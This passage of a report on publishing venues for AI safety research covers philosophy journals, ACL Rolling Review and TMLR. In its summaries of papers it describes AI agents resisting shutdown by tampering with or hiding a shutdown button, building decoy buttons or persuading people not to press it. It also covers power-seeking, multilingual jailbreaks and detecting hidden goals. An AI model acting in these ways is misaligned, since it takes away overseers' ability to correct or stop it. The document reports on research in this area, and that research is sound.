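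None of these ties was secret, and the fellowship existed to train people who could write such papers. The issue also included criticism of the worries that motivated the Center. Gallow developed his paper as a fellow and concluded that a central argument for those worries is mostly false. But a range of conclusions doesn't show that every paper was reviewed to the same standard. Anonymity gives little protection when an editor has already discussed the draft with its author, and someone else needs to choose the referees for an editor's own article. Separate acceptance rates for fellows and outsiders would be better evidence on this than the list of contributors.

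### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Elliott Thornley, another fellow, posted a draft of his article a week before the deadline. *Philosophical Studies* accepted it on April 8, 2024 and put it online on June 19. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether developers can build a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to influence whether anyone presses it. He is concerned with agents that could interfere with the button, unlike today's game-playing programs, which don't know about it.

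Thornley's first theorem links what an agent prefers to what it does. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button if it does nothing. It could lower the chance to 10%, perhaps by hiding a mistake, or raise it to 90% by misbehaving. The agent will lower the chance if it prefers to stay on and raise it if it prefers to be off. The main condition is that when the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers a higher chance of the preferred outcome. Thornley adds five other conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and does not mind tampering with the button as such.

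An agent with no preference about the button would escape this theorem, but the second theorem shows why that is hard to arrange. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three, because it prefers the long run with four to the long run with three. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one.

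This argument requires *completeness*, the condition that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often seem to violate it. Someone who cannot choose between careers in law and music may still be unable to choose after the law firm offers another $100 a year. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would make them prefer law. If an AI's preferences between short and long runs were incomplete in this way, it could care about finding facts without caring when it shut down. Thornley was exploring whether developers could train such agents.

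Thornley's third theorem implies that an agent may tamper with the button even when this takes time and energy it could spend on its task. A useful agent must be patient enough to give up something now for more later. If an agent would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, then, given his other conditions, it would also give up finding 50 facts now to keep running long enough to find 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to control the button.

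Another reply is that developers could train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the training had worked. An agent that had learned not to block people's access to the button might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. It might also dislike tampering in general, but not enough to pass up an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

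Developers can use the theorems to decide where to look, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of the conditions. The theorems are less useful for judging how likely trouble is. The 36 pairs are possible runs, which an agent may not meet equally often, and Thornley assumes that an AI will behave as though it had fairly stable preferences. Testing that assumption requires experiments on trained systems, although referees can check his proofs without them.

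### Would an AI with random goals seek power?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, from the 2012 *Minds and Machines* issue, predicts which way an agent will lean, which Thornley's theorems do not. Gallow separates two claims within the thesis. The first is that survival, stable goals and more resources would help an agent with most aims. The second is that an agent will probably pursue them. Only the second predicts what an AI will do, and it does not follow from the first, because pursuing something has drawbacks. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one.

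Gallow tests the second claim on a superintelligent agent he calls Sia, whose desires are random. He assumes that the strength of her desire for each outcome is independent of the others, has the same average for every outcome, and is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Sia then chooses the action with the highest expected value given her desires. For any two actions, such as acquiring resources and dancing the Macarena, every set of desires that favors the first has an equally likely counterpart that favors the second, so she is as likely to prefer one as the other.

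Gallow does find a bias when there are three or more options. Suppose one action leads to a single known outcome, while each of two others could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. The values of the four outcomes partly average out, so the certain action is more often extremely good or extremely bad. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the certain action is her best option about 40% of the time and her worst about 40% of the time, while each of the others is best about 30% of the time. Sia is therefore more likely to prefer actions that leave less to chance if her desires are random. Gallow sees no general reason why acquiring resources or improving her own intelligence would leave less to chance.

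Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several steps. In the first case, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If each is equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. This supports part of Bostrom's list, and Gallow accepts that such an agent might resist a shutdown meant to change its desires.

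In the second case, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and she is equally likely to want any of them most, she has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. So random desires favor actions that lead to more choices later. Gallow shows that this isn't a bias toward survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. She will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices.

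Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it does not by itself support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence. The obvious objection is that his result about pairs of plans implies little about groups of plans. If 90 of 100 equally likely plans begin by acquiring resources, Sia has a 90% chance of acquiring resources, even though no single plan is more likely than another. When Gallow posted a draft online, a critic argued similarly that most random goals would lead an agent to gain control early and use it later. Gallow answered that he was not at all confident about what would happen in that decision and was sure only of what he had proved about pairs.

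The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether gaining power opens up more plans than other first moves do. Gallow has some reason to doubt that it does, since other people and agents force Sia to make decisions, and a world without them might offer her fewer choices. But that is a guess about the world that his proofs don't settle.

In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out a different limitation, that Gallow assumes total ignorance about an AI's goals. Developers train their systems for particular tasks, so real goals will not be random. Gallow acknowledges this but grants the assumption because Bostrom's argument relies on similar ignorance, which seems fair. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strength of the convergence argument unsettled. They also agree that even an AI that wants power might not want it enough to destroy humanity, just as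 states seek power without destroying all their competitors.

In the special issue itself, Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines whether existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal can support Bostrom's argument, which needs such an account. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis that power is useful for most goals, but warns that it may predict little because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring.

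David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is more skeptical. In his article for the issue, "Against the singularity hypothesis", he argues against the idea of rapid self-improvement that Chalmers had defended in 2010. His working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading mathematical results meant to show that AI agents will seek power face five challenges. By publishing critics like Thorstad and Gallow, the editors gave the issue some of the protection that Awret's issues on the singularity had.

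### Ethics journals and newer free journals

Journals on technology and ethics publish a wider mix. In 2020, *Minds and Machines* published Iason Gabriel's "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment", about whose values an AI should follow. In *AI & Society*, Simon Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents built on language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. In *Ethics and Information Technology*, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that a chatbot's false statements are neither lies nor hallucinations, because the system is indifferent to the truth. *AI and Ethics* advertised a collection on the ethics, safety and governance of AI agents, with submissions due by May 31, 2026.

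Philosophers have also started journals that charge neither readers nor authors. Guido Löhr and Vincent Müller, who edited two of the earlier special issues, are editors-in-chief of *Philosophy of AI*. Löhr writes in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* that no other journal in the analytic philosophy of AI was fully open access. The first volume opens with the article by Cappelen and colleagues. Alignment is only one of the journal's subjects. The contents page of Philosophy of AI (2026) lists twelve articles in the second volume, on topics such as machine consciousness and human dignity, and none has alignment or loss of control in its title.

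The *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy* may suit papers like Thornley's better. LMU Munich announced on August 4, 2026 that the journal was open for submissions (*Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions*). It uses double-blind review, and its scope includes decision theory and the philosophy of AI.

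## ACL Rolling Review and language model safety papers, 2021–2026

Researchers who test the safety of language models can also publish at conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main ones, including its annual meeting, also called ACL. Authors submit their papers to ACL Rolling Review (ARR) rather than directly to these conferences. ARR has a shared pool of reviewers but is not a journal, because it publishes nothing itself. Each conference then chooses from the papers that ARR has reviewed.

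### Review first, acceptance later

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) sets several submission deadlines a year. Authors pick a subject area when they submit, and ARR uses it to find reviewers and an area chair. The reviewers write reports and the authors reply. The area chair then writes a meta-review, which summarizes the reports and scores the paper. The authors can *commit* the paper to a conference or revise it for a later cycle.

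Suppose the researchers with the detector for hidden goals submit their paper on January 5, 2026. *Main Conference*, ACL's call for papers for that year's meeting, lists March 10 as the date they receive the reviews and meta-review, March 14 as the deadline to commit the paper, and April 4 as the date ACL announces its decisions. One reviewer wants tests on models from another developer, and a second points out that the proof wrongly treats the test models as independent. The researchers can't fix both problems in four days, so they don't commit the paper.

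Instead, the researchers run the tests, repair the proof and resubmit on May 25. That is the last submission deadline for EMNLP 2026, another large NLP conference, according to its *Call for Main Conference Papers*. The researchers must link to their earlier version and, for every weakness the reviewers listed, either describe a change or argue against the criticism. The same reviewers return where possible, so the one who found the mistake can check the repair. From July 7 to 13 the researchers discuss the new reviews. They receive the meta-review on July 30, commit the paper by August 2 and learn EMNLP's decision on August 20.

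If EMNLP rejects the paper, its authors have until August 26 to commit it to AACL-IJCNLP, a conference in Hengqin, China, that takes papers from the same cycle. The conference decides on September 7 and does not require new reviews.

Authors who submit through ARR wait first for reviews and then for a decision. For ACL 2026, the second wait was three weeks and the whole process took under 13 weeks, compared with about 20 at NeurIPS. For EACL 2027, the European conference, the process takes about 14 weeks. The detector paper takes seven and a half months because its authors chose to revise it.

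ARR no longer counts a paper as under review once its meta-review is out, so authors could also have submitted theirs to NeurIPS by May 6. They would have had to start again there with new reviewers.

ARR allows eight pages for a long paper and does not require reviewers to read appendices. Authors may put lengthy proofs in an appendix, but the main text must contain the core of the proof and anything else reviewers need to judge whether the work is correct. ARR may desk-reject a paper that leaves such material to the appendix. Since December 2023, ARR has also required a limitations section, which does not count toward the eight pages. This section is useful in safety research, where researchers who plant hidden goals in a model need to disclose that they did so.

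### From TACL to a shared pool

NLP researchers had already tried to combine a journal with conferences. They modeled *Transactions of the ACL* (TACL) partly on the database field's journal. TACL reviews and publishes papers itself, and some of its authors can present their work at ACL's conferences, but ordinary conference papers still needed separate reviewers.

Submissions were already growing rapidly and preprints were undermining double-blind review when ACL adopted a set of short-term reforms. ARR was the more ambitious reform, and when ACL announced it, the organizers hoped it would use reviewers' time more efficiently, return decisions faster and produce better reviews.

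ACL Rolling Review held its first deadline on May 15, 2021, as a trial for that year's EMNLP, which also took ordinary submissions. The organizers of ACL and its North American counterpart, NAACL, then made a joint plan for their 2022 meetings. They told authors that submitting early would leave time to revise their papers and get new reviews before the conferences made decisions.

ARR deadlines initially came every month. In April 2022 ARR moved to a six-week cycle and gave authors five days to comment on their reviews. In 2026 the May, August and October deadlines were ten weeks apart. Someone who finishes a paper just after a deadline must wait more than two months to submit it, which is long for a rolling system but much shorter than a year.

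ACL's reformers at first proposed rolling review for all NLP papers. *The Future of Reviewing in the ACL Community* concedes that it suited only some venues. Researchers often write a workshop paper for one particular workshop, for example, so they gain little from reviews they could take elsewhere. The recommendations also included paying for a full-time employee, because volunteers could not keep the system running. Even so, the chairs of EACL, NAACL and ACL agreed to take submissions only through ARR for their 2024 conferences.

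A 2024 policy change probably mattered more to safety researchers. ACL had barred authors from posting preprints under their names during a period that began a month before submission. This was awkward for researchers whose colleagues learned of new results mainly from preprints. ACL lifted the ban for papers submitted from February 15, 2024, though papers that haven't been posted online under their authors' names still get priority in borderline cases. TACL also allows such preprints but cautions authors not to overpublicize them.

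### Where safety papers fit

ACL's conferences and workshops published few papers on language model safety until 2023. By one count, they published 7 in 2020, 34 in 2023 and 153 in 2024. About three-quarters of the 2024 papers dealt only with English.

Safety training in one language may not carry over to another. For a paper at ACL 2025, researchers tested ten leading models with harmful requests that mixed up to ten languages. These requests produced 46.7% more successful attacks than standard requests in English. A model's safety in a language also correlated with the resources available in that language.

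In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) describe a general type of safety failure in which a model may refuse a request but answer an equivalent one presented in translation, in several images or over several turns of conversation. They argue that researchers should work on this mechanism because nobody has solved jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) as a whole. They also suggest studying attacks that people can explain and that work across multiple models and harmful goals. The paper appeared in *Findings*, a companion series for papers not selected for a conference's main program.

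*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, ACL 2026) tries to repair such weaknesses. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers according to human preferences. If the reward model misses a harmful answer, the training won't discourage it. The ARES method searches for cases where both models fail, retrains the reward model to recognize harmful content, then uses it to retrain the language model. This made the language model substantially more robust on several safety benchmarks while preserving its abilities, though those benchmarks can't measure how it would cope with new kinds of attack.

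All three papers report experiments on how models respond to language, which NLP reviewers are well placed to judge. ACL Rolling Review also takes position papers and theory, but it expects every submission to contribute to the computational processing of language. Merely using a language model is not enough, so Thornley's theorems about shutdown buttons would probably be out of scope.

A safety paper's reviewers are harder to predict. The topic list for EMNLP in 2025 began with "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" (large language models), and ACL included the same area in 2026. EMNLP's 2026 list has "LLM Security" instead, and EACL's list for 2027 has neither. ARR's own current list, from which authors choose when they submit, has no safety area. The nearest are "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" and "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP". The detector paper could go under interpretability,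 where reviewers should understand the measurements inside the model but may know little about deceptive models. A paper on jailbreaks might go under ethics and get a reviewer who studies gender bias in translation.

ACL has one rule specifically for safety papers. According to AACL's *Author Guidelines*, authors who describe a way to make a model behave harmfully must contact its developers before submitting the paper. This gives the developers some time to fix the weakness before reviewers and readers learn about it.

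### Too many papers for the reviewers

In ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), ACL's peer review committee says that ARR faces a reviewing crisis. The 2025 cycles for ACL and EMNLP each brought more than 7,000 submissions. The editors gave figures for two cycles in 2026 in ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026):

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Increase |
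|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | 62% |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | 23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | 1% |

Assuming three reviews per paper, the average reviewer's load rose from about 3.7 papers to 4.8, and the average area chair's from about 7 to 12. In May the editors assigned more reviewing to authors with several submissions and lowered the qualifications required of reviewers. They admitted this might make the reviews worse.

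ARR had been adding to authors' duties for two years. From April 2024, at least one author of each paper had to volunteer as a reviewer. Some large labs defeated the purpose of this rule by naming the same senior researcher as the volunteer on all their papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025). So from May 2025, ARR could ask any qualified author to review.

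The editors also introduced penalties for "highly irresponsible" reviewers, including those who missed a deadline without warning, wrote extremely terse reviews, or seriously broke the rules on professional tone or the use of language models. These reviewers could not commit papers to EMNLP that year or submit to the next ARR cycle, which also delayed their co-authors on joint papers. The computer vision conference CVPR had already rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because of irresponsible reviewing. In January 2026 ARR added a milder penalty that prevented late reviewers from seeing the reviews of their own papers.

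Penalties encourage punctuality but don't teach people to judge an unfamiliar paper. ARR has also encouraged reviewers to try REVAS, a program that gives feedback on whether the criticisms in a draft review are specific and useful, without suggesting any of its own. In March 2026 it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The reviews improved after reviewers edited them, but this is weak evidence because the developers measured the improvement with REVAS itself.

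In June the editors thought there were simply too many good-faith papers. By September the peer review committee was also reporting spam, and it said 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. For the October 12, 2026 deadline, ARR will review only as many papers as it has reviewers for. Places go first to papers with a qualified person who agrees to review or serve as a chair, and who vouches that the paper is good enough for a top conference to consider. One person can do this for at most two papers. The other papers enter a lottery for any remaining places, and ARR desk-rejects those not drawn.

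This shares the work fairly, but it makes ARR harder to use for safety researchers from other fields. Under the 2025 rules, a reviewer needed at least two papers at ACL's main venues, so someone who had published only at NeurIPS would not have qualified. ARR broadened the criteria in August 2026, and authors can name someone from outside their team. That person doesn't have to work on the paper's subject, so a machine translation specialist can meet the reviewing requirement for an alignment paper without adding alignment expertise to the reviewer pool.

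### Keeping the same reviews

The best argument for separating review from acceptance is that authors can get credit for fixing a mistake. At ARR, the same reviewer can check a corrected proof before a conference decides on the paper, whereas NeurIPS would decide on the uncorrected version.

Revision doesn't save reviewers much work, though. The peer review committee says resubmissions need as many people as new papers do. A second conference or a workshop can save reviewers work by using the same reports. AACL-IJCNLP could do this with the detector paper, and ACL's *Student Research Workshop* accepts papers with ARR reviews without reviewing them again.

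Authors can't easily escape a bad ARR review. If they return to ARR, they must disclose the earlier version, and ARR treats a paper as new only if it is on a completely different topic. A paper with a meta-review score of 1.5 has to skip the next cycle. ARR's rules are inconsistent about papers that score 1. One passage bars authors from ever resubmitting them, while another allows ARR to desk-reject them if they come back within six months without a thorough revision.

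These rules stop authors from resubmitting an unchanged paper until they find lenient reviewers. But they also make the first reviewers more important, because someone who misunderstands a conceptual argument may misunderstand it again when the paper is resubmitted. Authors can ask for new reviewers if they give a reason, and the new reviewers don't see the earlier reviews until they have submitted their own. This is a sensible safeguard, provided the area chair accepts the reason and ARR can find a better-suited reviewer.

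ARR keeps its reviews private, so readers can't normally judge any of this. The main exception is a research collection where authors and reviewers can donate drafts, reports and scores. ARR may release this material once a conference has accepted the paper, or two years after submission if no conference has accepted it.

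## How Transactions on Machine Learning Research reviews papers, 2022–2026

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is a journal that reviews papers all year and publishes the ones it accepts. ACL Rolling Review also reviews all year, but it leaves the final decision on a paper to a conference. According to TMLR's *Contact Information*, volunteers run the journal entirely, within the organization that publishes the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). TMLR charges neither authors nor readers.

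TMLR aims to complement JMLR by quickly reviewing the shorter papers that people usually write for conferences. Its editors also want reviewers to judge whether a paper is technically correct and give less weight to how significant it seems. One reason they give is that a topic may become important even though mainstream venues don't accept it yet, which fits alignment research well. Fernando Pereira and Daphne Koller had each proposed one part of this plan at the NIPS debate in 2009.

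The journal opened on March 24, 2022. In *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022) reported that they had recruited over 150 action editors and over 1,500 reviewers, enough for 150 submissions a month. The number of action editors probably set that limit. At the journal's default maximum of twelve papers a year each, 150 action editors can handle 150 papers a month, while 1,500 reviewers writing six reviews a year each could cover 250. If more papers arrived than they could handle, the editors planned to close submissions temporarily rather than raise workloads or let reviews slow down.

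### From submission to decision

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) accepts only work that its authors have not published in another archival venue, which rules out expanded versions of conference papers. Authors submit a paper without their names and recommend an action editor. TMLR assigns an editor within a week, and that editor has another week to decide whether to send the paper to reviewers. Papers sent to reviewers become public, still without names, while the rest stay private.

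The editor needs at least three reviewers and can invite someone from outside TMLR's pool for a single paper, such as a statistician to check a proof. Members of the public can also volunteer if the editor approves. Reviewers have two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for a longer one. They may ignore the appendix, as at NeurIPS. But TMLR sets no page limit, so researchers can move a proof into the main text if they are willing to wait longer for reviews.

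TMLR reviewers don't give a score at first. They answer two yes-or-no questions, explain their answers, and list the changes they want, marking which ones are critical to their recommendation. Authors see each review as soon as it arrives, but the other reviewers and the public see the reviews only once all three are in, so that reviewers don't influence one another.

The authors and anonymous reviewers then discuss the paper in public for two to four weeks. The authors can upload any number of revisions during this time, so a reviewer can check a repaired proof before making a recommendation. Other people can comment under their own names. After the discussion, each reviewer recommends accept, lean accept, lean reject or reject, and the action editor aims to decide within a week. The editor must also rate the reviews, which the journal uses to identify its best reviewers and remove poor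 ones.

A TMLR editor can accept a paper, accept it with minor revision, or reject it. After a minor revision, only the editor checks the changes. TMLR has no "major revision" decision, so if a paper needs six months of new experiments, the editor rejects it but can offer to consider a substantially revised version. The researchers then send that version as a new submission and explain what they changed. According to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the editor can ask the same reviewers to review it.

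TMLR keeps rejected papers online with their reviews. Authors can add their names to a rejected paper, but then they can't resubmit it to TMLR. If they leave their names off but have posted a preprint with the same title, anyone can still identify them by matching the two. Later readers can also find the criticisms, which NeurIPS does not publish for most papers it rejects.

### The two questions

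TMLR's reviewers and editors base their decisions on two questions. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* calls the first the most important: "Are the claims made in the submission supported by accurate and convincing evidence?" The second is whether some people in TMLR's audience would be interested in the paper's findings, and whether the paper communicates them clearly.

When a reviewer finds that the evidence falls short of a claim, the authors can add evidence or narrow the claim. The detector paper's 100 test models share a starting point, so the researchers could repeat the experiment with models from several developers, which might take months. Or they could spend an afternoon changing the abstract to say that the detector works on models trained from this starting point. Authors and reviewers at most journals end up negotiating over claims, but TMLR makes this an official way to get a paper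 accepted.

Safety research could use more of this kind of review. The containment paper that JAIR published in 2021 had a sound proof, but its title went far beyond what the proof supported. A reviewer applying TMLR's first question, whether the evidence supports the claims, could have accepted the proof and still required a new title before publication.

Authors can also narrow a claim until it is true but nearly useless, for example that the detector worked on these particular 100 models. The second question is supposed to screen out such papers, but it is easy to pass, because a reviewer who is unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would. Reviewers may not reject a paper for lacking a novel method or failing to beat the best benchmark result. The criteria deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel".

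This leaves room for modest results and failures. If the detector had classified only 55 of the 100 models correctly, many conference reviewers would probably have rejected the paper. At TMLR, the researchers would only have to explain what some colleagues could learn from it, perhaps that a method several groups were planning to use doesn't work. Repeating someone else's experiment can also be enough, though a systematic study of when the published method fails has a better chance than a class report that reruns the experiment and finds nothing of wider use.

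### How long it takes

If everyone meets TMLR's deadlines, a short paper takes about nine weeks: one to assign an editor, one to screen the paper, two for the reviews and five for the discussion and decision. In practice it takes longer. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 97 days for short papers, six more than in 2023, and compares this with NeurIPS and JMLR. JAIR's *transparent publishing* (2026) has a more recent figure for another journal.

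| Outlet | Days from submission to decision | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| TMLR, short papers | 97 | Median, 2024 |
| TMLR, long papers | 113 | Median, 2024 |
| NeurIPS | 126 | 2024 conference |
| JAIR | 141 | Average time to acceptance, 2025 |
| JMLR | Over 200 | Median to first reviews and recommendation, 2021 |

JMLR's 200-day figure is old and, unlike TMLR's figures, includes no discussion with reviewers, because JMLR sends authors the reviews and the decision together. JMLR's papers also tend to be much longer, so TMLR's 113 days is the better comparison, and TMLR still looks considerably faster.

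TMLR is a month faster than NeurIPS, and authors also save the time they would have spent waiting for the conference deadline. But NeurIPS announces its decision date in advance, which helps authors plan a job application or a second submission. TMLR also closes for part of the winter. According to TMLR, it took no new submissions from December 2, 2025 to January 5, 2026.

Authors can't rely on the schedule the journal sends them. TMLR tells action editors to propose a decision within five weeks of the third review, which starts the discussion, unless the authors and reviewers are still talking. In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Robertson (2026) collected public records for 4,865 papers with at least three reviews and a decision. The median wait after the third review was 45.2 days. 82.5% of papers waited more than 35 days, and one in ten waited more than 72.5. The median has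 hardly changed since 2023.

Robertson's post gives February 6, 2025 as the date of its data but is dated February 6, 2026 at the end. The later year is almost certainly right, because about 72% of the 4,865 decisions, or roughly 3,500, were acceptances, and TMLR had published only about 1,735 papers by mid-December 2024. With the later date, the journal's total would have roughly doubled in the following fourteen months.

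Papers with long waits also fared about as well as the others. TMLR rejected 26.9% of papers that waited 15 to 35 days after the third review and 30.5% of those that waited 75 to 100 days. Only 330 papers were in the slower group, so chance could easily explain the gap. The records can't establish Robertson's conclusion that the extra time is "pure process latency". Some authors may have used the extra weeks to repair papers that the editor would otherwise have rejected, which would also keep the rejection rate flat. The public data don't show when reviewers submitted their final recommendations, so nobody can tell whether the time went to useful discussion or to waiting for those recommendations.

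More of the delay seems to come before the third review, the point from which Robertson counts, than after it. The official schedule allows about 28 days for that earlier stage. Subtracting the 45-day median from the 97-day one suggests it takes about 52 days, an overrun of about 24 days, compared with about 10 after the third review. This estimate is crude because the medians come from different sets of papers, but it fits action editors' complaints throughout 2024 that responsive reviewers were hard to find.

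TMLR had more than enough reviewers on paper. It received about 150 submissions a month that year, which would require about 5,400 reviews, and its 2,026 reviewers could have written over 12,000 at six each. But the pool had shrunk slightly, even though the journal had invited the first author of every paper it published. TMLR was also short of action editors, and more than doubled their number, from 202 to 418, by recruiting people who had published in TMLR and chaired reviewing at NeurIPS. That should get papers to an editor sooner, but each paper still needs three reviewers who respond to requests.

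### Limits on authors

In 2022 TMLR's founders said they might limit how many papers one person could submit. The journal now does so with a rule devised by Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, objects to the usual flat cap because it counts being one of twenty authors the same as writing a paper alone. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, has a flat cap of 20 papers per author in its 2027 policies.

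Under Shah's rule, every author starts the year with a budget. A paper with *a* authors costs each of them

$$f(a) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{2^p} + \frac{1}{3^p} + \dots + \frac{1}{a^p}}$$

so the cost falls as the number of authors rises. The number *p* controls how quickly it falls. (Shah's full formula has another term, which disappears with TMLR's settings.) TMLR specifies that someone who always writes alone can submit two papers a year, and someone whose papers all have nine authors can submit nine. The budget is therefore 2, and each nine-author paper must cost 2/9. That makes the bottom of the fraction 4.5 when *a* is 9, which requires *p* to be about 0.539. Reviewers and action editors get double the budget.

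| Authors per paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for reviewers and editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |

The detector paper would use 0.59 from each of its two authors' budgets, and both must have enough left. If the senior author had already put their name on six five-author papers that year and wasn't a reviewer, they would have only about 0.09 left. The junior author then couldn't submit the detector paper with them, even if they had submitted nothing else. Shah criticizes flat caps for blocking junior researchers in this way, but his own rule can also block them, though less often. A desk rejection also uses up budget, which gives authors a reason to check that their paper is in scope.

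Shah wanted to avoid rewarding people for adding authors who did no work. He assumes that the first author of a nine-author paper gets about 35% of the credit. Under TMLR's settings, someone who writes two papers alone then earns two papers' worth of credit, while someone who adds eight names to every paper can submit nine and earn about 3.2, so padding is still rewarded. Shah acknowledges that his general formula protects fully against padding only when *p* is 1, which would limit a researcher to five nine-author papers a year. TMLR chose to be more generous to large teams and relies on its rule that every author must have made a substantial intellectual contribution. Trading names doesn't help, because two people who each write one paper alone use 2 units in total, but about 2.4 if they add each other as authors.

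TMLR has a separate policy on language models, which make it easier to produce papers in bulk. Authors may use them as general-purpose tools but are fully responsible for the result, including any plagiarism or invented facts, and can't list a model as an author. Cho and colleagues wrote that the editors formalized this policy after a handful of suspicious cases, none of which the editors could confirm with confidence. Under the journal's FAQ, which is stricter than its current editorial policy, ideas and results should come from people, and authors must disclose the use of tools such as ChatGPT in a footnote.

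According to the acceptance criteria, a paper written by AI with little or no human involvement is unlikely to pass the second question, "at least with current AI systems". This is a prediction about quality, not a ban, so it will become less useful as the systems improve. Reviewers may use language models to polish their writing or look up notation, but they must read the paper and form their own opinion.

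### What an acceptance is worth

The main criticism of TMLR is that acceptance there is weak evidence of a paper's importance. In 2024 it accepted 69% of papers that reached a decision after review, or 51% if withdrawn and desk-rejected papers are counted. ICLR (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 27.4% of all valid submissions, which should be compared with TMLR's 51%. Among papers that ICLR either accepted or rejected, it accepted about 39%, compared with TMLR's 69%. By either measure, TMLR accepts nearly twice as large a share.

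TMLR's answer is to do the selecting separately, through certifications that it adds to some accepted papers:

- **Featured** papers are very high in quality, roughly the level that a top conference would choose for a talk or spotlight.
- **Outstanding** papers are exceptional and broadly significant, like the winner of a best paper award.
- **Survey** and **Reproducibility** certifications go to especially good papers of those kinds.
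- **J2C**, or journal-to-conference, marks papers that reviewers and editors consider suitable for presentation at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.
- **Expert** certifications go to papers by TMLR's most highly rated reviewers.

The Expert certification is not a judgment of the paper itself. In October, for example, TMLR (2025) gave it to the survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, along with a Survey certification, which is a judgment of the paper.

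The answer to the criticism is convincing for the best papers. Cho and colleagues report that 33 of 908 papers, or under 4%, received a Featured certification, apparently in 2024 although they write 2023. That makes the certification much harder to get than an acceptance at NeurIPS. The editors can also award an Outstanding certification a year or more after publication, once other researchers have had time to try the method. Conferences usually choose their best papers before then.

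But even after adding that year's 28 Survey, 22 Reproducibility and two Outstanding certifications, more than nine in ten papers had none of the four. For those papers, acceptance mostly means an editor was satisfied with the evidence. A hiring committee looking for exceptional researchers can reasonably give that less weight than acceptance at NeurIPS, though NeurIPS decisions depend a good deal on which reviewers a paper gets. TMLR's certifications have a similar weakness, because they start from the opinions of the few people who reviewed the paper.

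A company deciding whether to use the detector has little reason to care whether the method is novel, but it needs to know whether the evidence supports the claims and which models they cover. An acceptance from TMLR addresses both questions, and the company's engineers can read the statistician's objection and the authors' reply.

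## Safety papers in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2022–2026

In an online discussion of TMLR, one machine learning researcher said people in the field submit to journals either because their work greatly exceeds eight pages or because conferences have rejected it several times. The researcher thought the best TMLR papers were probably at least as good as the best conference papers, and suggested more tentatively that length might help readers distinguish the two kinds of journal submission. Another participant had reviewed three papers for the journal and found all of them fairly bad and hard to understand.

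Several prominent safety papers in TMLR were clearly too long for a conference. TMLR publishes hundreds of papers a year, so a few examples can illustrate how its rules work for safety research, but not how well it reviews such research in general.

### Surveys of open problems

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) examines what was then the central method for training language models to behave as people want. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to train the language model.

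Each step can go wrong. Suppose a question is so hard that people prefer a convincing wrong answer to the right one 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts people's preferences accurately will score the wrong answer higher. If developers then train the language model hard enough to earn high scores, it will give the wrong answer nearly every time. Collecting more comparisons from the same people won't help, because it only adds stronger evidence that they prefer the wrong answer.

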